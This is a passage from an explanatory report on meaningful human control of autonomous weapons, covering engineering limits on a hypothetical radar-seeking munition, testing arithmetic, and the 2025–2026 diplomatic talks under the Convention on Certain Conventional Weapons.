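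Software can enforce the simpler limits. A geofence keeps the munition out of marked areas, and envelope protection on some aircraft blocks commands that would take them beyond safe limits. An inspector can test such limits by ordering the munition to break them. A rule like "avoid places where ambulances are likely to be" is much harder to program. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the moral limits to remain imprecise, so people would still have to decide whether a particular launch falls within them.

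People and machines also need compatible models of the situation and of each other's abilities. If a driver believes the car is in control while its software treats the driver as in control, nobody may be steering. In the hiring example, the software learned from current employees' interviews and performance reviews, so its measure of competence may differ from the employer's. In the radar example, engineers could replace the word "radar" on the display with a list of the matching signal features and the civilian equipment that shares them, so that the commander does not think the munition recognises radars.

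Nobody should be responsible for more than they have the authority to control, or have authority over more than they are able to control. A driver may have the authority to take over but lack the ability if the car sounds its alarm at the last second. To check the munition, an engineer could list everyone who would have to answer for a strike and ask what each of them can change, what they know and how long they have. The operator, who has only a light and a button, would immediately fail this check. The army could then give the operator a picture and more time, or make somebody else responsible.

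Finally, what the machine does should be clearly linked to the decisions of people who know they are responsible. Whoever approves the target profile should realise they are making a moral decision as well as a technical one. After a strike, an investigator should be able to find that decision easily. Engineers would therefore log each version of the profile, its test results and the name of the person who approved it. The army could rehearse an inquiry by picking a past strike at random and timing how long it takes to find who chose each setting.

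Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think a system that completely lacks any one of these four properties is not under meaningful human control, but they don't claim that having all four is enough. Each property comes in degrees, and they don't say how much of each a given system needs. The properties are therefore more useful as questions to ask about a munition than as a pass-or-fail standard.

### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

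More specific proposals for weapons come from Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint project of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC. They want the people using a weapon to be reasonably certain of its effects and to exercise their own judgement over the use of force in each attack. They describe three kinds of control:

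- **On the weapon.** Designers and users can restrict the types of target, narrow the target profile, limit the area and duration of the search, and limit the weapon's effects. Fail-safes can make it return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or leaves its area.
- **On the surroundings.** An army can use the weapon where there are no civilians, or keep them away with exclusion zones, barriers and warnings.
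- **On how people and the machine interact.** Trained users can supervise the weapon, veto an attack or switch the weapon off.

Boulanin and colleagues expect armies to need all three in most situations, and to rely more on some when another is weak. If the enemy can jam the radio link, for example, a supervisor may be unable to intervene, so the profile should be narrower and the search shorter. In a town, where it is hard to keep civilians away, the army would need tighter limits on the weapon and closer supervision. The researchers think weapons that target people will probably always need human supervision, but those that attack only objects might sometimes do without it.

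Navies already combine such limits. Goalkeeper, a gun system that defends ships against missiles, can fire by itself. According to van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, crews allow this only in open water and against fast incoming missiles. Such targets are easy to identify, and falling debris does less harm at sea than over land.

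Boulanin and colleagues also warn that decisions made early in a weapon's development can't replace controls at the point of use. Even if an engineer has written an excellent target profile, the commander still has to find out who is in the area before using the weapon.

### What smaller limits achieve

This example uses invented numbers to show how limits on area and duration might work. Suppose that civilian transmitters capable of misleading the munition appear at a rate of 0.02 per square kilometre per hour. Over 100 square kilometres and two hours, the munition encounters 0.02 × 100 × 2 = 4 of them. If it mistakes 1% of these for radars, the army should expect 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 wrongful strikes per sortie, or one every 25 sorties. The table compares this with three ways of reducing the risk.

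| Attack | Encounters per sortie | Wrongful strikes per sortie | Wrongful strikes in 500 sorties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 square kilometres, two hours | 4 | 0.04 | 20 |
| Half the area and half the time | 1 | 0.01 | 5 |
| Half the area, leaving out a town with three-quarters of the transmitters, for two hours | 1 | 0.01 | 5 |
| Original area and time, but the munition mistakes only 0.1% of transmitters | 4 | 0.004 | 2 |

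The calculation is too simple. It assumes that the munition detects every transmitter in the area and searches for the full time, although it would stop searching once it found something to attack. The first two rows also assume that transmitters are spread evenly, when real ones cluster around roads, hospitals and towns. A commander who knows where they cluster can exclude those places from the search. In the third row, leaving out the town reduces the risk as much as halving both the area and the time, and the munition can still search for two hours.

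The calculation also treats mistakes as random, whereas the munition in the radar example would attack the ambulance's transmitter every time. If 1% of the misleading transmitters always trigger an attack and the rest never do, the expected number of strikes stays the same, but they all hit people with the same equipment. The army could then prevent these strikes by identifying that equipment and correcting the profile.

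The most serious omission is the army's purpose in flying the sorties. A sortie with half the area and half the time does only a quarter of the searching. If the commander sends four of them to cover the original area for the original time, the expected number of wrongful strikes returns to 0.04. Smaller limits therefore help only if the army searches less overall, chooses places with fewer civilians, or uses the breaks between sorties to check what has changed. A rule that limited each flight but not the number of flights might achieve very little.

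### Deciding in advance

Many of these limits are what van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO call prior control. People make the decision before the moral problem arises, when they have time to think but know less about the situation. With realtime control, people decide as the problem arises, when they know more but may have to hurry. The researchers recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and using realtime control for late adjustments.

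Van Diggelen and colleagues hold that people should make all moral decisions, though machines may carry them out. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that somebody made at launch. The case is less clear for a mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's sound, or an unmanned boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. The radar munition is probably closest to the mine, because people chose the type of target but not the particular one. Van Diggelen and colleagues concede that the boundary isn't clear and that experts have to judge each case.

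They describe reusable "team design patterns" to help designers divide the work. In one, a person sets a rule before the mission, such as forbidding a surveillance drone to fly low over civilians, and the drone follows it. In another, the machine detects that a situation may be morally sensitive and leaves the decision to a person. A munition designed this way might stop its attack and call the operator whenever it detected anything unusual about a signal. But it might not have detected anything unusual about the ambulance, whose transmitter matched the profile. The munition would also need a working radio link, or a rule to abandon the attack if nobody answered.

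### What tests can show

The 1% misidentification rate would have to come from tests. If the munition ignored 300 civilian transmitters in a row, its makers could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. To be equally confident that it was below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 in a row. Both figures assume that the transmitters in the tests are typical of those the munition will encounter. Boulanin and colleagues say complete predictability is impossible, because engineers can't foresee how a system will behave in every situation. Combat may not reveal a problem quickly either. At 0.04 wrongful strikes per sortie, there would be about a two-in-three chance of no wrongful strikes in the first ten sorties.

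Testers could measure operators' understanding by playing them recordings of 50 signals and asking which ones the munition will attack. The total score could be misleading. Suppose the munition classifies 48 signals correctly but would attack the other two, which come from ambulances. An operator who thinks it never makes mistakes will score 96% but fail to predict the attacks on the ambulances. Testers should therefore report separately how well operators predict the machine's errors.

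Time to intervene is easier to measure. Suppose the munition takes 12 seconds to hit a target after selecting it. The picture takes two seconds to reach the operator, who needs six seconds to recognise an ambulance and one to press the abort button. The command takes another two seconds to reach the munition. The total is 11 seconds, which leaves one to spare. If jamming adds a second in each direction, the command arrives too late. Making the munition circle once more before it dives would probably help more than training the operator to react faster. Testers should also time operators at the end of a shift, because an average for rested operators would not show the slowest responses.

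Van Diggelen and colleagues propose three broader measures. They would ask people how much control they felt they had, check whether they had the expertise, time and awareness to decide well, and ask them afterwards whether the team had behaved ethically. In an early trial, eight soldiers on a treadmill walked through a virtual town after an explosion, working with a simulated, unarmed robot dog. The soldiers felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. Some thought control was important but did not want the extra work of approving many of the robot's actions.

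The trial helped the researchers decide what to change in the next version, but with eight people and an early design, it couldn't show which arrangement gives soldiers the most control. Feeling in control is also weak evidence of being in control, since the operator with a light and a button might feel in charge until the first mistake. This is a good reason to compare people's reports with their behaviour, as *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* does for drivers.

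Baum and colleagues also consider more distant reasons, and asking users afterwards whether they approve can miss failures to follow them. For example, a launch crew might be satisfied with a strike that broke the army's own rules.

Some researchers have used the philosophical conditions of tracking and tracing as a test. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), Suryana and colleagues applied them to interviews with 103 Tesla users. They found gaps between what drivers expected and what the cars did, and that drivers did not consistently follow the required procedures. Their method shows where control fails but doesn't produce a compliance score. This may be more useful to an engineer, because a score of 80% wouldn't show whether the other 20% included a serious failure, such as one involving an ambulance.

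### Who checks, and when

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, gives a method for identifying who should do the checking. Users first divide the system into parts, including its surroundings, makers and regulators. They then list the people who control it directly and those who influence it from further away, trace the chain of control between them, and look for backups in case a link fails. Calvert criticises Kwik's framework for weapons, in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, for concentrating on the operator and leaving out other people who influence the weapon.

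An army that followed these steps might notice that nobody was training its operators to recognise civilian transmitters. The framework is less helpful to engineers trying to make the munition distinguish an ambulance from a radar, because Calvert leaves the technical side of tracking to others. Calvert also says that research on measuring meaningful human control is still under way. In earlier work on cars, Calvert and colleagues scored how much control each person involved could exert. Such a score might help compare designs, but an army would also need to know whether one person had the knowledge while somebody else had the authority.

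Verdiesen and colleagues also organise the checks by time. Their framework, as Calvert describes it, has three layers: the technology, the people who work with it, and the institutions that govern them. Each layer needs some form of control before, during and after a weapon's use, which makes nine controls to check for. Before launch, for example, a ministry can review the munition and operators can set its limits. Afterwards, engineers can reconstruct what it did, and a commander can explain the attack to an outside body that can impose consequences. Verdiesen and colleagues found that one of the nine controls was missing, because no institution oversaw a weapon while it was in use.

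This may be unavoidable in a single two-hour flight, but not over a campaign of 500 sorties. With the original limits in the radar example, such a campaign would lead to about 20 wrongful strikes on average, the first at about the 25th sortie. An inspector who reviewed the strikes every day and could suspend the flights might prevent most of the 19 that would follow. But the inspector would need evidence from outside the munition, such as a hospital's report of a missing ambulance.

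### When an approved weapon changes

Humans can lose control of even a munition that has passed every test if it keeps learning after approval. Suppose it gets better at finding hidden radars, but the share of misleading civilian transmitters it mistakes for radars rises from 1% to 3%. The expected number of wrongful strikes over 500 sorties then rises from 20 to 60, while its certificate still shows the old figure.

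Calvert treats a machine's learning from experience as one way control can improve. Learning improves control only if the machine learns what people want it to learn and they know how it has changed. A munition could become more accurate while its commander lost control of it, because the commander had trained with an earlier version and could no longer predict what it would do. Verdiesen is more pessimistic in *The Design of Human Oversight in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, and thinks the autonomy, interactivity and adaptability of AI in weapons make control in the strict sense impossible. Verdiesen proposes human oversight to reduce the unintended consequences.

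With the munition, though, the army can prevent learning in the field. Engineers could collect data from its flights, retrain the software on the ground and treat the result as a new weapon that has to pass the same tests again. Operators would also retake the test on predicting its mistakes. This would slow improvements, which could put the army at a disadvantage if the enemy kept changing its radars. But a commander who launches an untested version doesn't know how risky the launch is.

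Fixed software can become dangerous too, because its surroundings change. A hospital may buy new transmitters after the tests. The enemy also has good reason to look for whatever the tests left out, and could imitate civilian signals. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest methods for detecting "concept drift", a change in the relationship between what a system senses and the right answer. These methods generally need correctly labelled examples, so they would work better for the munition if people reported its mistakes. The crew may change as well, and an operator who passed the tests with one munition might later have to supervise six.

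These changes are a problem for anyone who wants certification to replace some human control. Mary Cummings, whose proposal Calvert discusses, argues for certifying machines to take over certain tasks they do better than people. Jean-Paul Skeete would have a senior person make the strategic decision and leave the attack to a certified system, but acknowledges that engineers have no established methods for testing such systems rigorously, both for wrong actions and for failures to act.

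A certificate should therefore apply only to a particular version of the munition, used in specified surroundings by a crew trained to use it, and should expire when any of these changes significantly. An army at war will be tempted to rely on an expired certificate, so whoever checks the certificate needs the authority to stop the launch.

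## What have states agreed about human control of weapons?

By the end of November 2026, states had agreed that autonomous weapons need human judgement and some form of control to comply with the law of war. They had not agreed how much control is enough or when people must exercise it, and they had put off deciding whether their planned rules will be binding. Diplomats spent three years arguing over the wording, and their edits are a good guide to what each government means by control.

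### A forum that works by consensus

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 member states can add protocols on particular weapons, but they decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. A group of governmental experts does most of the work. In 2023, the members told this group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Governments could therefore discuss what a treaty might contain without agreeing that there should be one.

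The consensus rule gives the most reluctant governments a lot of power over the wording, but it also keeps them in the talks. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting, India, Japan and South Korea defended the forum because the major military powers belong to it. South Africa, which wants a treaty, also warned against moving the talks elsewhere.

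Some observers and former military officials think states should consider negotiating outside the Convention, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). States did this for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, after talks inside the Convention had produced weaker rules. The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban.

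### Two earlier standards

The experts agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019, which SIPRI reprints in its yearbook. They affirmed that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. They said much less about control, stating that "human-machine interaction" could take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that the weapon's use is lawful. This requirement is weak because even an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on is interacting with the weapon.

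The United States prefers to speak of human judgement rather than control. Under Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in 2023, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The American government had explained in a 2018 paper for the talks that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, settings and even the functions of one weapon, and that exercising judgement doesn't require anyone to control the weapon by hand.

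The directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons. Senior officials must approve most new kinds before development and again before armed forces receive them, but some are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks. In the radar example, the army could probably satisfy the directive with nobody watching the munition, as long as officials had approved it, realistic tests had gone well, and the commander had used judgement in setting the area and time. The update the president ordered in June 2026 may change this standard.

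### The draft of December 2025

The experts' draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), combined the two vocabularies. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which joins the American "appropriate" and "judgment" to the campaigners' "control". States should ensure this through measures that include:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations and there is due regard for ethical considerations;
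- effects that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control, with limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- no significant change to the mission by the weapon itself, for example through learning, unless a person intervenes;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself;
- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

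Engineers and commanders already know how to apply most of these limits. But the draft contained no numbers, so the perimeter and time limit that the commander set in the radar example might have satisfied it. The munition did not need a radio link, because it could meet the fourth condition by destroying itself after two hours. The commander would have had more difficulty with the second measure, and with a separate prohibition on using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. An officer who never asked what else might match the target profile could hardly claim to have anticipated the weapon's effects.

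The last measure is surprisingly strict. If "military objects" has its usual meaning, then under this measure states should not aim these weapons at soldiers at all, which is close to the ban on targeting people that the ICRC wants. However, it was only one item in a list of things states "should" do, and according to the draft's heading, no part of it had consensus until every part did.

### What went and what stayed

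The experts adopted their final report by consensus. It is officially dated 4 September 2026, but the meeting ran into the early hours of the 5th. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had proposed stopping the clock. The table compares the report with the December draft.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The standard | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
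| Ethical considerations | Due regard for them in the chain of command | No reference |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | Not mentioned, but later drafts included them | No reference |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in both | No reference |
| Weapons that change their own mission | No significant changes without human intervention | Missing, according to France |
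| Making and transferring unlawful weapons | States must refrain, with narrow exceptions | Paragraph removed |
| Responsibility and accountability | Both stay with people and states | Measures on both remain |

In the new standard, the word "human" applies only to judgement. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered three days before the adoption, had urged delegates to apply it to control as well. A geofence also controls a munition in a sense, so a government could argue that technical limits are enough once a person has used judgement in setting them. The wording may matter little, though, since most people would assume that the control is human too.

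The timing of control is more important. In June 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked delegates whether people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. The delegates evidently said yes, since Italy's delegate said in September that under the report people exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". A launch decision made two hours before a strike can therefore count as human control.

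If people may exercise control in advance, they need to know what the weapon will do, so dropping the terms "predictability" and "explainability" is harder to justify. A United Nations transcript from the final session records Mexico welcoming these terms as foundations for meaningful human control. Some delegations objected that the terms were not agreed in humanitarian law and that states understood them differently. The chair tried to keep them by explaining to delegates what each one required (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026), but they were removed before the adoption. The text still requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and its likely effects. The chair had changed an earlier version of this requirement because, he said, actual understanding is difficult to ensure.

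Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened widely supported provisions. The American delegation had described its concern as technical, saying that the report should state legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything else. That is reasonable, and it would explain moving predictability into a list of good practices, but it would not explain omitting predictability from a document with no legal force.

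Not every cut weakened the text. The chair removed the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have made existing duties look optional. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the decision, but omitting the paragraph may do less damage than including it with weaker wording would have done.

States also disagreed about which law human control is meant to uphold. The December draft referred to international law, "in particular" humanitarian law. According to another United Nations transcript, Panama argued that other branches, such as human rights law, also apply in armed conflict. Human Rights Watch says that the report covers only humanitarian law, but the chair's summary mentions "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could be broader. Both descriptions concern law that applies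 in armed conflict, so the report offers little to people facing armed police robots in peacetime.

### Which weapons the text covers

Paragraph 25 of the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components "operating together". The system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The American delegation called this description one of the group's two main advances, because the talks had long failed to produce a shared definition.

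According to a United Nations transcript, the chair recorded before the adoption that the group understood the paragraph to depend on what a system can do, not what its makers designed it for. A munition that normally waits for an operator's approval would seem to count if somebody can switch off the approval requirement. The radar munition also counts because it can kill, even though the army aimed it at equipment.

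The chair also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets", meaning a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. A category like "enemy radars" doesn't qualify, because the system selects which objects in the category to attack. Scharre and Horowitz give a similar reason for treating some missiles as in-the-loop weapons.

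The edges of the definition are less clear. The legal scholar Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), points out that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". Under that wording, a military weather station that helps a missile battery would not have been part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording requires only that components operate together, so they could be linked much more loosely. In a network of sensors and software, a different part might identify the target each time, and Sari thinks that parts which are not themselves weapons might then need a legal review. The chair maintained that the new wording means the same as the old. If Sari is right, some decision-support software could fall within the definition, although the states that agreed to it may not have intended this.

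### One text, several readings

Türkiye put its interpretation on record a few hours before the adoption. Its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. In Türkiye's view, a weapon may act autonomously within mission parameters a person has already authorised. On this reading, the commander who chose 100 square kilometres and two hours did what the text requires, provided the attack complied with existing law. Türkiye also opposed using the report as a step towards a binding treaty.

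Russia told the preparatory meeting the following week that human control is important for complying with the law, but that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm in war.

Austria wants to avoid a "myriad of national approaches", which its delegate warned could undermine international law. The delegate also said that people must always remain in control of autonomous weapons. Austria still joined the consensus, but complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted losing the ethical considerations and practical guidance on how to apply judgement and control.

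Human Rights Watch considers the report significantly watered down but a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Before the session, the ICRC (2026) had asked states to preserve the draft's definition and prohibitions. The report contains both, though the definition is reworded. The ICRC also proposed that a later treaty ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature.

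Türkiye, Russia and Austria could all accept the same paragraphs because they don't say how much control is enough. The report still has some value for those who wanted more, because a government that uses an autonomous weapon without any human judgement can no longer say that states have never agreed such judgement was necessary. But it can say that its programmers used their judgement, and other governments would then have to argue about whether that was enough.

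### The mandate of November 2026

The Convention's member states met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for their Review Conference, where they had to decide what to do with the experts' work. Peru's ambassador chaired the committee that dealt with autonomous weapons, and the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni presided over the conference.

Support for binding rules was broad. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations. Seventy of them belonged to the Convention, a majority of its 128 parties. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news service Jurist. The second count used a looser criterion, so the difference between the two doesn't show that support grew.

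Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama together led the push for a binding protocol. Other European governments were more flexible. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but would accept a mix of binding and political commitments. France could support negotiations but was ready to work on any mandate that everyone would accept. Britain emphasised keeping the consensus and did not ask for a treaty in its September statement.

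The United States favoured voluntary norms. In September it had asked for several years of further work, with more sessions and specialist subgroups, and for states to share information about their own practice. Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Its objections to the rules of procedure forced negotiators to cancel some formal meetings, and they spent the last night arguing over a few words.

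The conference gave the experts a mandate to "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. Thöni told reporters that some countries had refused the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). States will decide only when the drafting is finished whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

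Leaving open whether the rules will be binding means reluctant governments can help write them in detail without first agreeing to be bound by them. But these governments may also resist every strict provision in case the text becomes a treaty, or accept strict provisions and then refuse to make them binding. Austria had said beforehand that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would not settle the remaining disputes. The new mandate is better than a discussion mandate because it should produce a text, but any member can still block that text in 2028.

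Thöni called the outcome a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted it, and a diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

### Which accounts of control fit the text?

All three of Crootof's imagined states could have joined this consensus, even the one that accepts the original programming as enough human control. That state has the weakest case, because the report connects control with lawful use, and a programmer cannot know where someone will use the weapon years later. But the state could call programming a form of indirect control.

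Horowitz and Scharre's account is closest to the report, because both tie control to lawful use and let people exercise it before launch. Article 36 and Sharkey could treat the report as a minimum and ask their own governments for more. But they cannot claim that states have agreed to require a fresh judgement about every attack, or to adopt Sharkey's rule against approving a machine's single recommendation.

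The report gives less support to the view that a person must decide on each death, which Heyns defended on grounds of dignity. It treats compliance with the law as the purpose of control and no longer refers to ethical considerations. A state can still hold that letting a machine choose its victims is wrong even when the attack is lawful, but it will have to argue for this in the new talks.

The text contains about half of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory. The law covers many of the moral reasons their tracking condition concerns, such as the duty to spare ambulances, but showing that a system responds to those reasons is harder without explainability and traceability. Wood would be more satisfied, because the states have not required weapons to respond to moral reasons.

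The tracing condition fits better because the report also requires that people be able to understand a weapon. A chain of command can show who must answer for an attack, but that person may still not feel responsible for it.

Sparrow argued that people cannot justly be held responsible, so he would object that governments have simply declared them responsible. A declaration doesn't make a careful commander blameworthy for killing an ambulance crew. It could oblige the commander to answer to the families, as Kiener's volunteers do, but that would be fair only if the commander knew enough about the munition before launching it. States removed the provisions on predictability and traceability, which would have done most to make armies supply that knowledge.
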